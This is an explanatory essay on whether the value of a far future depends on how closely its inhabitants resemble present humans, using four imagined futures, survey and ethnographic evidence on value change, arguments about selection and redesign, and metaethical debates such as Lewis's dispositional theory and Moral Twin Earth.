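# Does the value of a future depend on how closely its inhabitants resemble us in values and experience?

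## What the question asks

In ethics and in thinking about the long-term future, drift is change over time in what a population values or in the kinds of experience it has. Drift may be for the better, for the worse, or neither. Values have already changed a good deal within recorded history, and they could change much more over the thousands or millions of years that humanity or its successors may last. The inhabitants of the far future may want, feel and admire things that present humans do not. The question is whether this difference would make their future less valuable.

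A future could go wrong by keeping our values as well as by departing from them. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, lists many ways in which a rich and peaceful society could still lose most of the value it might have had. One is to keep characteristically early-21st-century values and miss the progress that long reflection would bring. Another is for its values to lose their connection to human values and drift "into worthlessness". Specific examples of futures help to explain when drift is a loss and why.

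### Four futures

In Familiar people, humans live on Earth and a few other planets ten thousand years from now. They fall in love, keep secrets, mourn their dead, argue about what is fair, and tell jokes that we would mostly understand.

In Changed people, the inhabitants are biological descendants of present humans, with much the same senses and emotions. They have given up romantic love and privacy. Households of forty raise children together, anyone may read anyone else's letters, and a person who becomes infatuated waits for it to pass, like a cold. The inhabitants are glad of the change and read old love stories with pity.

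In Unfamiliar minds, conscious beings sense magnetic fields and merge, for a season at a time, into a single mind of several thousand members. The merging brings a feeling that no human has had and no human language has a word for. The beings' lives are good by their own values.

In "Goals without experience", machines have settled the galaxy and turn its matter into whatever serves their goals. They plan, solve problems and nearly always succeed. They feel nothing, neither pleasure at success nor frustration at failure.

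A stock example close to Goals without experience is the paperclipper, an imagined agent whose only aim is to make paperclips. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an even simpler example, an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". Few people would care which way the switch pointed, and the essay concludes that meeting a goal cannot be enough to make an outcome valuable.

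Values and experiences can each drift without the other. Changed people have changed greatly in what they value but very little in what they can feel, since they still become infatuated but no longer prize it. Their experiences have drifted somewhat, however, because none of them knows what thirty years of marriage are like. The description of Unfamiliar minds leaves their values open. If they prize knowledge, friendship and fair dealing as much as present humans do, their experiences have drifted but their values have not. Goals without experience allows a starker version, in which the machines follow a charter written by present humans, so they build libraries, keep promises and compose string quartets. Their aims match human aims exactly, but they have no experiences.

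Value distance measures how far two sets of values differ, for example by the share of pairwise choices on which they disagree. Suppose one population ranks honesty above comfort and comfort above privacy, while another ranks comfort above honesty and honesty above privacy. They disagree on only one of the three pairs, honesty against comfort, so the distance is 1/3. The measure leaves out experience, so the machines with the charter are at distance zero from the people who wrote it. It also counts a trivial disagreement as heavily as a serious one unless someone adds weights.

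### Four claims

A person who thinks Changed people or Unfamiliar minds a worse future than Familiar people might have any of four claims in mind.

The intrinsic claim is that resemblance to present humans in itself makes a future better. In a weak form, resemblance is one good among others, and enough happiness or knowledge could make up for its absence. In a strong form, nothing else has value without resemblance. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* takes a view close to the strong form, on which the experiences of animals and other beings count "insofar as they are similar to human experience".

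The standard claim is that present human values are the standard for judging how good any future is, whatever its inhabitants think of it. Whether resemblance matters then depends on what those values favour. If they favour variety, or happiness in any kind of mind, Unfamiliar minds could rank above Familiar people.

The evidence claim is that resemblance has no value in itself, but that departure from present values makes it more likely that something good has been lost. On this view, departure matters only when we lack better information, because someone who knew what is good and every relevant fact about how the inhabitants live would learn nothing more from hearing that their values differ from ours. A commenter on *Morally valuable post-human futures?* takes roughly this position, arguing that likeness to humans can be a useful heuristic for avoiding mistakes, but that it is unreasonable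 to assume that conscious experiences are valuable only to the extent that they resemble human ones.

According to the partiality claim, present humans have stronger reasons to care about a future whose inhabitants resemble them, even though a future with different inhabitants may be just as good. Similarly, parents have stronger reasons to look after their own child, without thinking that the child's life is worth more than a neighbour's.

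Applied to the examples, the claims give these results.

| | Familiar people | Changed people | Unfamiliar minds | Goals without experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic claim** | Best, other things equal | Worse, because their values are unlike ours | Worse, because their experiences are unlike ours; perhaps worthless on the strong form | Gains least, since nothing in it resembles human experience |
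| **Standard claim** | Good, so far as it contains what present humans prize | Loses whatever present values assign to romance and privacy; the inhabitants' gladness counts only if present values count it | Open, until one knows what present values imply about new kinds of flourishing | Little or no value, if present values require that someone feels something |
| **Evidence claim** | No special cause for worry | Cause for worry, which knowledge of their lives could remove | Cause for worry if their values have departed from ours, and harder to remove | Adds nothing: the absence of experience is already known |
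| **Partiality claim** | Strongest reasons to care | Perhaps equally good, with weaker reasons to care | Perhaps equally good, with weaker reasons still | No loss of value follows from unlikeness; whether there is anyone to care about is a further question |

It is possible to accept any one of these and reject the rest. Consider somebody who believes that human ways of living have a special worth which would remain if present humans stopped believing in it, that every being anywhere has equal reason to promote them, and that drift is no sign of loss in any other respect. That person holds the intrinsic claim alone. (Strictly, nobody can hold the intrinsic and evidence claims together, because the evidence claim denies resemblance any worth of its own. A person can still think resemblance valuable and also take departure as a sign of further losses.)

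A person could accept the standard claim alone. Suppose she measures every future by present values, and thinks those values are chiefly abundance and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this kind of outlook "easygoing liberalism". It holds that people should get to live the lives they want, and that it matters little which lives they choose. If she expects almost any surviving society to be rich and free, whatever else it values, she has no reason to treat drift as a warning sign. Her outlook also doesn't require any special concern for people who resemble her.

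Someone else may accept only the evidence claim. He thinks that pleasure is good wherever it occurs and that this was true before humans existed, so he rejects the intrinsic and standard claims. He may also care about all beings equally, yet he can expect a society that no longer values pleasure to end up with less of it. A person who holds only the partiality claim thinks Unfamiliar minds are as good as Familiar people, denies that present values are the final measure, and sees no general danger in drift, but would still work harder for Familiar people out of loyalty.

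### Concepts the arguments rely on

**The value of an outcome.** Calling one future better than another compares two outcomes, and Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to make that comparison numerical. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. If Changed people has a value of 0.4, it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of a best feasible future and a 60 percent chance of extinction. They acknowledge that some moral views do not allow such numbers. They define extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor replacing it. Goals without experience therefore counts as extinction if no humans remain and its machines have no moral value.

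**Reasons to promote an outcome.** How good an outcome is and how much reason anyone has to bring it about are separate questions. Consequentialists link them by holding that a person ought to do whatever would be best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) illustrates the central difficulty for this view with the case of a person who can prevent two murders only by committing one. Two murders are worse than one, yet most people still find it natural to say that the person should not kill. Some philosophers add that certain values call for a response other than promotion, such as respect. So someone can consistently accept that Unfamiliar minds would be an excellent outcome and deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about.

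**Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons.** Agent-neutral reasons are reasons that everyone shares; agent-relative reasons depend on the agent's own relations and attachments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates Thomas Nagel's way of drawing the line with a telephone call to a friend. The reason for calling might come from either of these principles, where *p* is any person and *A* any event:

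- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The principle about "someone" would equally support a call to a stranger that gave as much happiness, so the reason it gives is agent-neutral. The principle about friendship mentions *p* in its condition, so the reason it gives is agent-relative. Utilitarianism, in its usual form, relies on agent-neutral reasons, and egoism relies on agent-relative ones. The partiality claim is that if *A* will benefit beings who resemble *p*, then *p* has extra reason to promote *A*. This reason is also agent-relative, but the claim resembles egoism only in this formal respect. By the same principle, Unfamiliar minds would have extra reason to favour their own kind.

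**Well-being.** A person's well-being is what is good for that person in itself. Happiness may be good in this way, but money is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories into three families. Hedonists say that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The usual test of this view is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences she liked, such as those of writing a great novel, while she wrote nothing. Desire theorists say that well-being is getting what one wants, so a user who wanted to write the novel has missed something. A hard case for this view is John Rawls's example of a brilliant and fully informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Objective-list theorists say that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond any pleasure or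 satisfied desire they bring.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the theories seldom conflict in practice under present conditions, because money, health and education tend to help people on all three. A civilisation able to design new kinds of beings could create cases where the theories disagree, such as "happiness machines", which live in bliss without autonomy or growth, or people engineered to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. The theories already differ somewhat over Changed people. A hedonist judges these people's lives by how they feel and a desire theorist by whether they have what they want, while an objective-list theorist with romantic love on the list will count its absence as a loss however glad they are. Unfamiliar minds raises the further question of whether a single theory fits every being whose life can go well or badly. Most philosophers assume that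 one does, though some would have one theory for humans and another for non-humans.

**Moral realism and anti-realism.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The traditional form of the view adds that these facts are objective. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes several ways of rejecting this. Noncognitivists deny that moral judgments aim at truth. Error theorists think that moral judgments aim at truth but are never true. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think they depend on what people think or feel, much as a diamond's price depends on people's attitudes while its being made of carbon does not.

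The difference appears in the comments on *Morally valuable post-human futures?*. A commenter imagines aliens who lack love or humour and so see no value in human experience, and is convinced they would be mistaken. The essayist, an anti-realist, replies that the aliens would disagree with his values but that nothing could show them to be objectively wrong. However, anti-realism does not by itself commit anyone to the standard claim, because an anti-realist may choose to judge each future by the values of its own inhabitants.

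**The total view** holds that a population's value is the sum of its members' lifetime welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes an early version from Derek Parfit, on which the best outcome, other things equal, is the one with the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living. A large enough population can therefore make up for low welfare per person. Ten billion people with a welfare of 80 each give a total of 800 billion, and a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each give a total of 1,000 billion, so the larger population is better although its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion, and *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, treats it as the most prominent objection to the total view. The total view gives no weight to resemblance itself, so a unit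 of welfare adds the same amount in Unfamiliar minds as in Familiar people.

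## How values and experiences change over long periods

### Measuring how far values have moved

To illustrate value distance, suppose Ana and Ben each rank five futures. Three are prosperous and differ only in whether people spend their evenings singing, dancing or painting. In the fourth everyone is poor but safe, and in the fifth everyone is tortured. From best to worst, Ana ranks them singing, dancing, painting, poverty, torture, and Ben ranks them painting, dancing, singing, poverty, torture. They disagree about all three pairs of prosperous futures but agree about the other seven pairs, so the distance between them is 3/10.

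Carla agrees with Ana about the evenings but ranks torture above poverty. That is one disagreement in ten, a distance of 0.1. By this measure Carla is much closer to Ana than Ben is, although Ben differs from Ana only over pastimes.

Ana could correct for this by weighting each pair of futures by how much she thinks they differ in value. Suppose she values the five futures, in her order, at 100, 99, 98, 40 and −100. The gaps between all ten pairs add up to 918. Her disagreements with Ben involve gaps of 1, 2 and 1, so their weighted distance is 4/918, or about 0.004. Her disagreement with Carla involves a gap of 140, which gives about 0.15. This looks more sensible, but it relies on Ana's weights, and Carla, who presumably values the futures quite differently, would get a different figure.

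Even with weights, the measure leaves out experience. Most of the evidence below does too, because surveys and ethnographies record what people approve of far more often than what their lives feel like.

### What surveys and ethnographies show

The World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative national samples since 1981, is the usual source on recent change. Seventy-six countries took part at least twice between 1981 and 2022, providing answers from 406,185 people to 40 questions asked in all seven rounds. Country averages moved further apart on 27 of those questions. The spread grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 percent on whether obedience is important in a child. Between each country's first and latest rounds, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent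 in Pakistan.

The divergence in values between countries has exceptions. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, and among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values diverged between the first two decades but not between the last two. Within countries there is no general trend, though American National Election Studies data show that political opinion in the United States became more polarised between 1988 and 2024.

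Countries can also move away from their own past values without diverging from each other. Australia moved 21 points on obedience and Pakistan 17, in opposite directions. Had both moved 20 points in the same direction, the gap between them would have stayed the same, but each would have ended up about as far from its own earlier values. An influence that moves countries in the same direction may well exist. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2026) reports that Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna analysed answers from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries and found that more educated people tend to hold values closer to those of Western societies. This is a correlation, so it does not establish whether schooling changes people's values.

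Other evidence suggests that some values have stayed fixed. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographic writing on 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. They predicted that no society would think any of these bad. In 3,460 paragraphs from sources published over three centuries, they found 962 such judgments, and 961 were positive. The exception was a report that the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, admired open theft as a show of dominance, but seven other passages recorded the Chuuk approving of respect for property. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used software to extend the search to ethnographies of 256 societies, and found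 most of the seven values in most societies.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Curry and his colleagues recorded whether a society approved of each behaviour, but did not measure how it ranked them. They had the impression that some societies put family before group and others put group before family. Two societies could approve of all seven values but rank them in opposite orders, which would reverse all 21 pairs and put the societies at the greatest possible distance, 1. The two bodies of evidence also cover different subjects. The seven questions on which countries diverged most include homosexuality, prostitution, divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide, none of which is among the seven cooperative behaviours. In a published comment on the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom made the related objection that people everywhere also moralise about sex and the treatment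 of the dead, which a theory of morality as cooperation has trouble explaining.

How much has stayed the same also depends on how abstractly we describe it. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases conversations on the subject between the economist Robin Hanson and other writers. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that instrumental values change a great deal while a core, such as the experience of happiness, has changed much less. Hanson replied that ancient people cared less about happiness than we do. He also said that a person might accept losing a song if hip hop survives, losing hip hop if music survives, and losing music if people still enjoy something difficult and expressive. He could find no principle for deciding where in this sequence to stop. He told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that a visitor from antiquity would be troubled by, among other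 things, the abandonment of the old gods, the loss of respect for elders and the importance we give to romance. Mowshowitz thought, though nobody can test this, that an ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and, on reflection, endorse most of these changes.

We can't learn much from surveys or ethnographies about Familiar people, who live ten thousand years from now. The survey spans forty-one years, or 0.4 percent of that time. Suppose that a population changes its mind on 5 percent of pairwise choices in forty years. If it keeps reversing choices that it has not yet reversed, it will disagree with its ancestors on every choice after 800 years. If choices flip back and forth at random, it will disagree with them on close to half within about a thousand years, which is the average for two unrelated rankings. If human biology keeps most choices fixed, disagreement might reach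 10 percent and stop. In all three cases, the change after forty years is the same 5 percent. The survey also covers a particular period, after decolonisation and around the end of the Cold War, and its 40 repeated questions cannot detect a value that nobody had thought of in 1981. Because every respondent was human, the answers cannot show what other kinds of minds would care about.

Since the record is so short, most arguments about the far future rely on the causes of change instead. There are four main ones.

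### Transmission and adaptation

Children pick up values from parents, friends, schools and stories, but they never copy them perfectly, and small losses add up over generations. Suppose 99 percent of a value's holders pass it on in each generation, and nobody else adopts it. With generations of 25 years, 37 percent of the original share remains after 2,500 years and less than 2 percent after 10,000. Converts can make up the loss, so imperfect transmission does not have to erode a value, but it makes change likely even without any other cause.

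Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a December 2025 talk that evolution gives people drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, and that they learn the rest of their values from their culture. In his account, each generation distils that culture into more abstract ideas, such as justice or utilitarianism. If he is right, the abstract ideas could change in a few generations while the drives stay much the same.

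Distance, like time, causes values to diverge. A message takes more than four years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. Millidge pointed out that a civilisation that wanted to settle there would have to send successors able to think for themselves between messages. The faster these successors' values diverge, the smaller the region that can share one set of values.

Adaptation is change in response to new circumstances. When a way of life becomes harder or less rewarding, people adjust what they do, and their children grow up seeing the new practice as normal and eventually as good. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says forager values gave way to farmer values because farming rewarded hierarchy and obedience. He says growing wealth has since eased that pressure, so people in rich countries now behave like farmers at work and like foragers at home, where they prefer equality,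 travel and art. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Benjamin Enke found signs of adaptation in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups with more trade and money told more stories featuring trust, helpfulness and moral rules that apply to everyone. He calls the evidence that markets caused this difference tentative.

Similar circumstances do not always produce similar values. Income per person in Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Over that period, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened by half. Even if we knew that people in the far future will be rich, we therefore could not infer what they will value.

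### Selection

Selection can change a population's values without anyone changing their mind. This happens when groups or minds differ in their values, pass those values on, and grow or survive at different rates because of them. Small advantages are enough. A group that starts as one person in a million, with an annual growth rate 0.1 percentage points higher than everyone else's, will make up half the population after about 14,000 years.

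The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) makes the pessimistic case, arguing against the assumption that evolution tends to produce more worthwhile forms of life. He describes two futures in which it produces less worthwhile ones. In one, people have copied their minds into computers and compete for work. A mind that buys its arithmetic from a specialist program does better than one that does its own, and the same becomes true of other abilities. Eventually nothing is left that resembles a whole human mind, and perhaps nothing that is conscious. The economy continues and is more complex than any today, but it contains nobody whose welfare matters. This is close to Goals without experience, although no one in Bostrom's story chose it.

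In Bostrom's other future, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on repetitive work. Humour, dancing, art and conversation may have survived among humans partly because they show off abilities that are hard to fake. If minds could prove their abilities with less effort, those that gave up these activities would outcompete those that kept them. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such outcomes, by changing which traits give a competitive advantage.

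A life without leisure could still be pleasant, so showing that future workers would lose their leisure is not enough to show that they would be unhappy. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a reposted passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2017) asks whether workers who are software copies of human brains would suffer or enjoy their work. He warns against answering by imagining oneself working constantly and never seeing one's family, because what matters is how the worker feels.

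Hanson treats selection as the normal course of history. His most confident prediction, in Lantz's paraphrase, is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. He expects values that serve a function to last and thinks the ones at risk are mere by-products. He dismisses the paperclipper as a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary setting would favour, and he expects future AIs to have real experiences and to inherit many of our quarrels. Grace was less sure and doubted that anyone could add conscious joy to an AI with little extra effort.

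In his writing on cultural drift, Hanson worries about the opposite danger, that selection has become too weak. He uses "drift" more narrowly than it is used here, to mean change that selection does not correct. In the past, many small cultures competed, and those with harmful habits tended to shrink or disappear. Now a few very large cultures share much of the world. They seldom collapse, and their norms change quickly, so harmful norms can spread a long way before anything checks them. Hanson offers falling birth rates as an example. He calls a norm harmful if it makes a culture less likely to last and grow, so a change could be harmful in his sense and still improve people's lives.

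Millidge agrees with Hanson that weak competition is no safeguard. He argues that organisms with slack drift at random, mostly towards bad outcomes. He accepts that competition among trillions of AIs could be fierce but denies that it must eliminate everything of value. Plankton compete intensely and remain diverse, because no organism can be good at everything and because a species becoming common gives an advantage to others that specialise against it. Competition also rewards cooperation among social animals, and he traces many familiar values to this. Affection helps partners stay together, curiosity helps animals learn, and anger deters cheats.

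He lists the conditions his argument depends on. Agents must be roughly equal in power, because one that could overrule all the others combined would not need to cooperate. They must be able to gain from trade, communicate, and remember who cheated. Cheating must be possible, because many of our values exist to prevent it. Agents must also lack the computing power to work out in each case whether betrayal would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as "do not steal". AIs might fail to meet several of these conditions. They might read one another's thoughts, or have enough computing power to assess every case. They might also merge, perhaps temporarily as slime moulds do, which would make them close to Unfamiliar minds.

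A commenter on the published transcript argued that Millidge had confused caring about friendship for its own sake with acting like a friend because it is advantageous. The commenter said that an agent that only acts like a friend will turn on its allies when circumstances change, and saw no value in that kind of friendship. Another commenter compared a society of such agents to a world containing only corporations, which keep agreements and guard their reputations but have no inner life. Someone defending the talk conceded that competition does not reliably produce goodness and that future cooperation might leave humans out.

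The disagreement between Bostrom and Millidge depends largely on whether experience and sincere attachment help a mind to compete. If a mind works better because it enjoys the work, or is a better ally because it truly cares, selection will tend to keep those traits. If mechanisms that use fewer resources can do the same jobs, Bostrom's futures become likely even in a world that meets all of Millidge's conditions, because those conditions secure cooperative behaviour but don't require that anyone feel anything. Human history is a weak guide to which will happen, because the creatures that evolved to love their friends had brains that could not calculate every betrayal or be copied. Minds shaped by a very different competition would also probably approve of their own values, as we approve of the ones evolution gave us.

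Another premise is that competition will continue, but Bostrom thought that global coordination might control it. Hanson fears successful coordination, because a civilisation able to control how its descendants change might never leave the solar system and would slowly decay. This fear is part of his case for accepting strange descendants, including artificial ones.

### Deliberate redesign

People can also change values or experiences on purpose, by altering genes, brains, upbringing or software to produce a chosen trait. This can be much faster than the other three processes, and it can change experience directly. Evolution took a very long time to give some birds a sense of magnetic fields, but a designer might one day add that sense to a human mind within a generation.

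Hanson thinks that something similar is already happening with AI. Companies train their products to act as though they shared human values, much as adults pressure children to behave well until the behaviour becomes their own. Millidge suggested connecting human brains directly to AI systems, so that people could join a society of merged minds. Merging can create values that neither original mind had. In an example from the comments on his talk, a mind that wants staples merges with a much stronger one that wants paperclips, and the combined mind gives paperclips 99 percent of the weight and staples 1 percent.

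Redesign can also go further than anyone intended, because each change alters the people who decide on the next. Imagine that one generation removes jealousy. Its children, who have never felt it, see little point in exclusive couples and arrange their households differently. Their own children find romantic love a nuisance and stop encouraging it. The result is something like Changed people. Each generation approved of its own step, but the first might have refused if someone had proposed all of them together. (Whether approval of this kind makes the result any better is a separate question.)

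Designers could instead try to stop further change. If minds can copy themselves exactly, they could pass on their values without errors, and a sufficiently powerful government could suppress competitors and forbid further redesign. The result would be lock-in, in which one set of values is fixed for a very long time and can no longer be corrected. Lock-in would have to hold everywhere, because a single lineage that escaped it and reproduced faster would bring selection back.

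## Whose values set the standard

In Changed people, the inhabitants are glad to have given up romantic love and privacy. Many people today would think this future worse than Familiar people for that reason. Whether either side is mistaken depends on what the word "good" refers to.

### Three readings of "good"

On the **fixed reading**, "good" means what present people would value on reflection. Anyone who holds the standard claim reads the word this way. What is good stays the same even if later generations change their minds. If present people would still value romance and privacy after learning all the facts and thinking hard, then Changed people lacks two goods, even after everyone who missed them has died.

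The words "on reflection" matter here. Many of our ancestors condemned lending money at interest. Had they seen how loans work in a modern economy, some would probably have changed their minds, because they objected to people ruining one another and had assumed that lending did this. A world with banks may therefore have been good by their reflective values even while they opposed it. Similarly, a present person might recoil from the idea of a household of forty, live in one for a year and come home impressed. On the fixed reading the later opinion is the better guide, so Changed people could turn out to be as good as Familiar people. But the inhabitants' own approval does not make it so. (Present people might also reflect and still disagree with one another.)

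On the **shifting reading**, "good" means what the people living at the time would value. Andy Egan's *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?* (2021) describes a family of views of this general kind, on which people who think very different things, at the same time or at different times, can each be largely right. Changed people is then a good future, because its inhabitants value the way they live. Drift in values cannot lower a future's value, because the standard changes with the population's values. A future can still go badly if its inhabitants don't get what they value, for example if the households of forty keep breaking up and nobody looks after the children.

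This reading is hard to use for choosing between futures. Suppose a government must choose between a policy that leads to Familiar people and one that leads to Changed people. Each future is the better one by the values of those who would live in it, so the government needs some further standard. The reading also makes success too easy, because a government could improve the future by breeding people who are delighted with very little. And if a future passes the test whenever none of its inhabitants would object to it, an empty world passes. Someone could add that a good future must have inhabitants, but in an empty world that requirement couldn't come from the inhabitants' values, because there are no inhabitants.

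Some people drawn to the shifting reading may really hold a fixed reading with tolerant values. A woman might say that she wants whatever future its own inhabitants would like. She is still judging that future by a value she holds now. If it would trouble her to learn that the inhabitants happily spend their lives staring at a wall, she also cares about something besides their approval.

On the realist reading, what is good does not depend on what present or future people would value. Both can be wrong, and only distance from the truth matters. Suppose there are ten important choices between ways of living, and present people are right about seven of them. The inhabitants of Changed people disagree with us about two. If they have corrected two of our mistakes, they are wrong about one choice. If they have made two new mistakes, they are wrong about five, and if they have done one of each,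 they are wrong about three, as we are. Their value distance from us is 0.2 in every case, so we cannot tell from it whether they are closer to the truth than we are.

### Lewis on who "we" are

A defender of the fixed reading has to say who the "present people" are and whether the phrase always refers to the same group. David Lewis faced this problem in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989). On his theory, roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, so facts about value reduce to facts about our psychology. Lewis listed several questions that this definition leaves open, including who "we" are.

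The word "we" can be read in two ways. The sentence "In fifty years the prime minister will be 110" may be about the person who holds the office now or whoever holds it then. On the shifting reading, "we" means whoever is alive at the time, so the inhabitants of Changed people are right when they say that romance is not a value. On the fixed reading, "we" means the actual people of today, so our dispositions decide and theirs are irrelevant.

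Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles". In his account, someone who calls a thing a value claims the widest agreement the facts will support. She means that all of humanity would be disposed to value it, or failing that, people nowadays, or at the very least herself. Roughly, then, what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes, as Nolan (2021) writes in *What Would Lewis Do?*.

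A further difficulty is whether cruelty would have been good if people disposed to value it had existed instead of us. Lewis said that his theory does not quite imply that it would, but "comes too close for comfort". Fixing "we" to mean actual people as they actually are blocks the implication. Cruelty is then not a value even in the imagined world, because we do not value it. But the people in that world could fix "we" to themselves in the same way, and they would be equally correct to say that cruelty is a value.

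The same problem arises over time. We can decide that "good" will always mean what people of our century would value on reflection, and by that standard Changed people may well fall short. But its inhabitants can decide that "good" will always mean what people of their century would value on reflection. Lewis's definition explains why we use our rule, but it doesn't make our rule better founded than theirs.

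### Whether two societies really disagree

If two societies each use "good" for what their own members would value, they may only appear to disagree. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that moral disagreement is not like this. Their thought experiment adapts one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers is a chemical other than H₂O. The word "water" there refers to that chemical. An Earth chemist who says that water contains hydrogen and a Twin Earth chemist who denies it can both be right, and they will stop arguing once they compare samples.

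The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains the moral version, which targets naturalists, who think that moral properties are natural properties, such as producing happiness. Naturalists need to explain how "right" refers to one natural property and not another. Suppose they say that it refers to whatever property regulates our praise and blame, and that on Earth this is maximising happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth are very like us, but a different property regulates their praise and blame, perhaps following certain rules whatever the result. "Right" then refers to maximising happiness on Earth and to following those rules on Moral Twin Earth.

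Suppose an Earthling says that it is right to break a promise when this would make people happier, and a Twin Earthling says that it is not. If the naturalist's account is correct, both speak truly and, like the two chemists, they do not disagree. Horgan and Timmons think the two obviously do disagree, so they conclude that the account must be wrong. In *Moore on Twin Earth*, Neil Levy identifies their opponent as Richard Boyd, who defended moral realism with a causal theory of how words refer. Levy argues that their attack on Boyd fails.

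Future people whose values differ from ours could form a Moral Twin Earth. One of them might travel back in time and try to persuade a married couple to join a household of forty. The couple say that romantic love is good, and the visitor says that it is not. They seem to contradict each other, since the visitor thinks the couple are mistaken. But if each side were only reporting what its own century would value on reflection, there would be no contradiction, just as a caller in Lisbon who says "I am in Lisbon" does not contradict a friend in Oslo who says "I am not". This counts against any account of "good" that ties its meaning to each speaker's own society. Sean Holland (2001), in *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth*, discusses Moral Twin Earth in connection with theories like Lewis's.

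Realists can say that the couple and the visitor are talking about the same thing and that at least one side is wrong about it, but they then have to explain what makes it the same thing. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) suggests that there are moral kinds, comparable to natural kinds such as gold. Someone who believes that gold grows underground like a root is still talking about gold, because his beliefs do not determine which metal the word refers to. If moral words work like this, people with very different moral views can still disagree.

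The philosopher David Merli offers naturalists three other replies in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002). First, he argues that Horgan and Timmons describe their case in too little detail, and that it loses its intuitive force when someone adds more. Second, he argues that anyone who takes the details seriously has reason to revise the first impression that the two sides disagree. Third, he suggests that the last "ought" before a person acts expresses an attitude, so people can conflict over what to do even if their moral words refer to different properties.

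Merli's final suggestion fits the case of the visitor well. The couple cannot join the household and stay as they are, so they and the visitor are in conflict whatever "good" means. Without time travel, however, only one side can act. Present people can make Changed people more or less likely to exist, and Changed people cannot argue back.

### What our ancestors would have thought of us

People in the past would have condemned much of the present world. A devout villager of 1500 might have been appalled by religious toleration, bank loans and daughters who choose their own husbands. Most of us think he would have been wrong about all three. We are to the far future roughly what he is to us, so we may be making the same sort of mistake when we condemn Changed people.

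One reply is that each generation can judge only by the values it has. The villager's values are worse than ours by our standard, and so are those of Changed people. Both results were guaranteed, because every set of values ranks highest by its own standard.

Values can appear to improve steadily even when they aren't improving. Suppose a society has ten moral questions, each with two possible answers. Once a century it picks a question at random and tosses a coin to decide whether to switch its answer. A historian who scores each century by the answers of her own day will give her own century ten out of ten, the previous century nine or ten, and the distant past about five, so she will see a long climb towards the truth. A historian a thousand years later who scores the past by the answers of her day will also see a climb, but one that ends in the later century.

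Our belief that our ancestors were wrong is therefore not, by itself, evidence that values improve over time. The reply succeeds against the argument that future people will be wiser than us merely because we seem wiser than past generations.

Some reasons for doubt remain, because our ancestors were sometimes wrong by their own standards. People who wanted to burn witches believed witches used demonic powers to harm their neighbours. They were wrong about the facts, and their own wish to protect innocent people should have led them to oppose the burnings. We can recognise this mistake without assuming our values are superior. We might be making similar mistakes about Changed people if we assume that forty parents must neglect their children, or that people without privacy must feel constantly watched.

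Other disagreements would survive full information. The villager might learn everything we know and still put the honour of God above personal freedom. What we should conclude depends on how we read "good". On the shifting reading, it is a mistake for him to judge our world by his values or for us to judge Changed people by ours, but anyone who adopts that reading already accepts this. On the fixed reading, his values are not the standard, so his disagreement is no evidence against ours. For a realist it is some evidence, since it suggests that sincere and well-informed people can miss the truth. But the inhabitants of Changed people can miss it too, so doubting our disapproval gives a realist no reason to trust their approval more.

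Doubt about our own values also doesn't make drift harmless. If we are right about seven choices in ten, changing one at random has a 70 percent chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Random drift would be an improvement on average only if we were wrong more than half the time. The ancestor argument still gives us good reason to find out how people in an unfamiliar society live before condemning it, especially when our objection depends on a guess about their lives.

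### A good that nobody cares about

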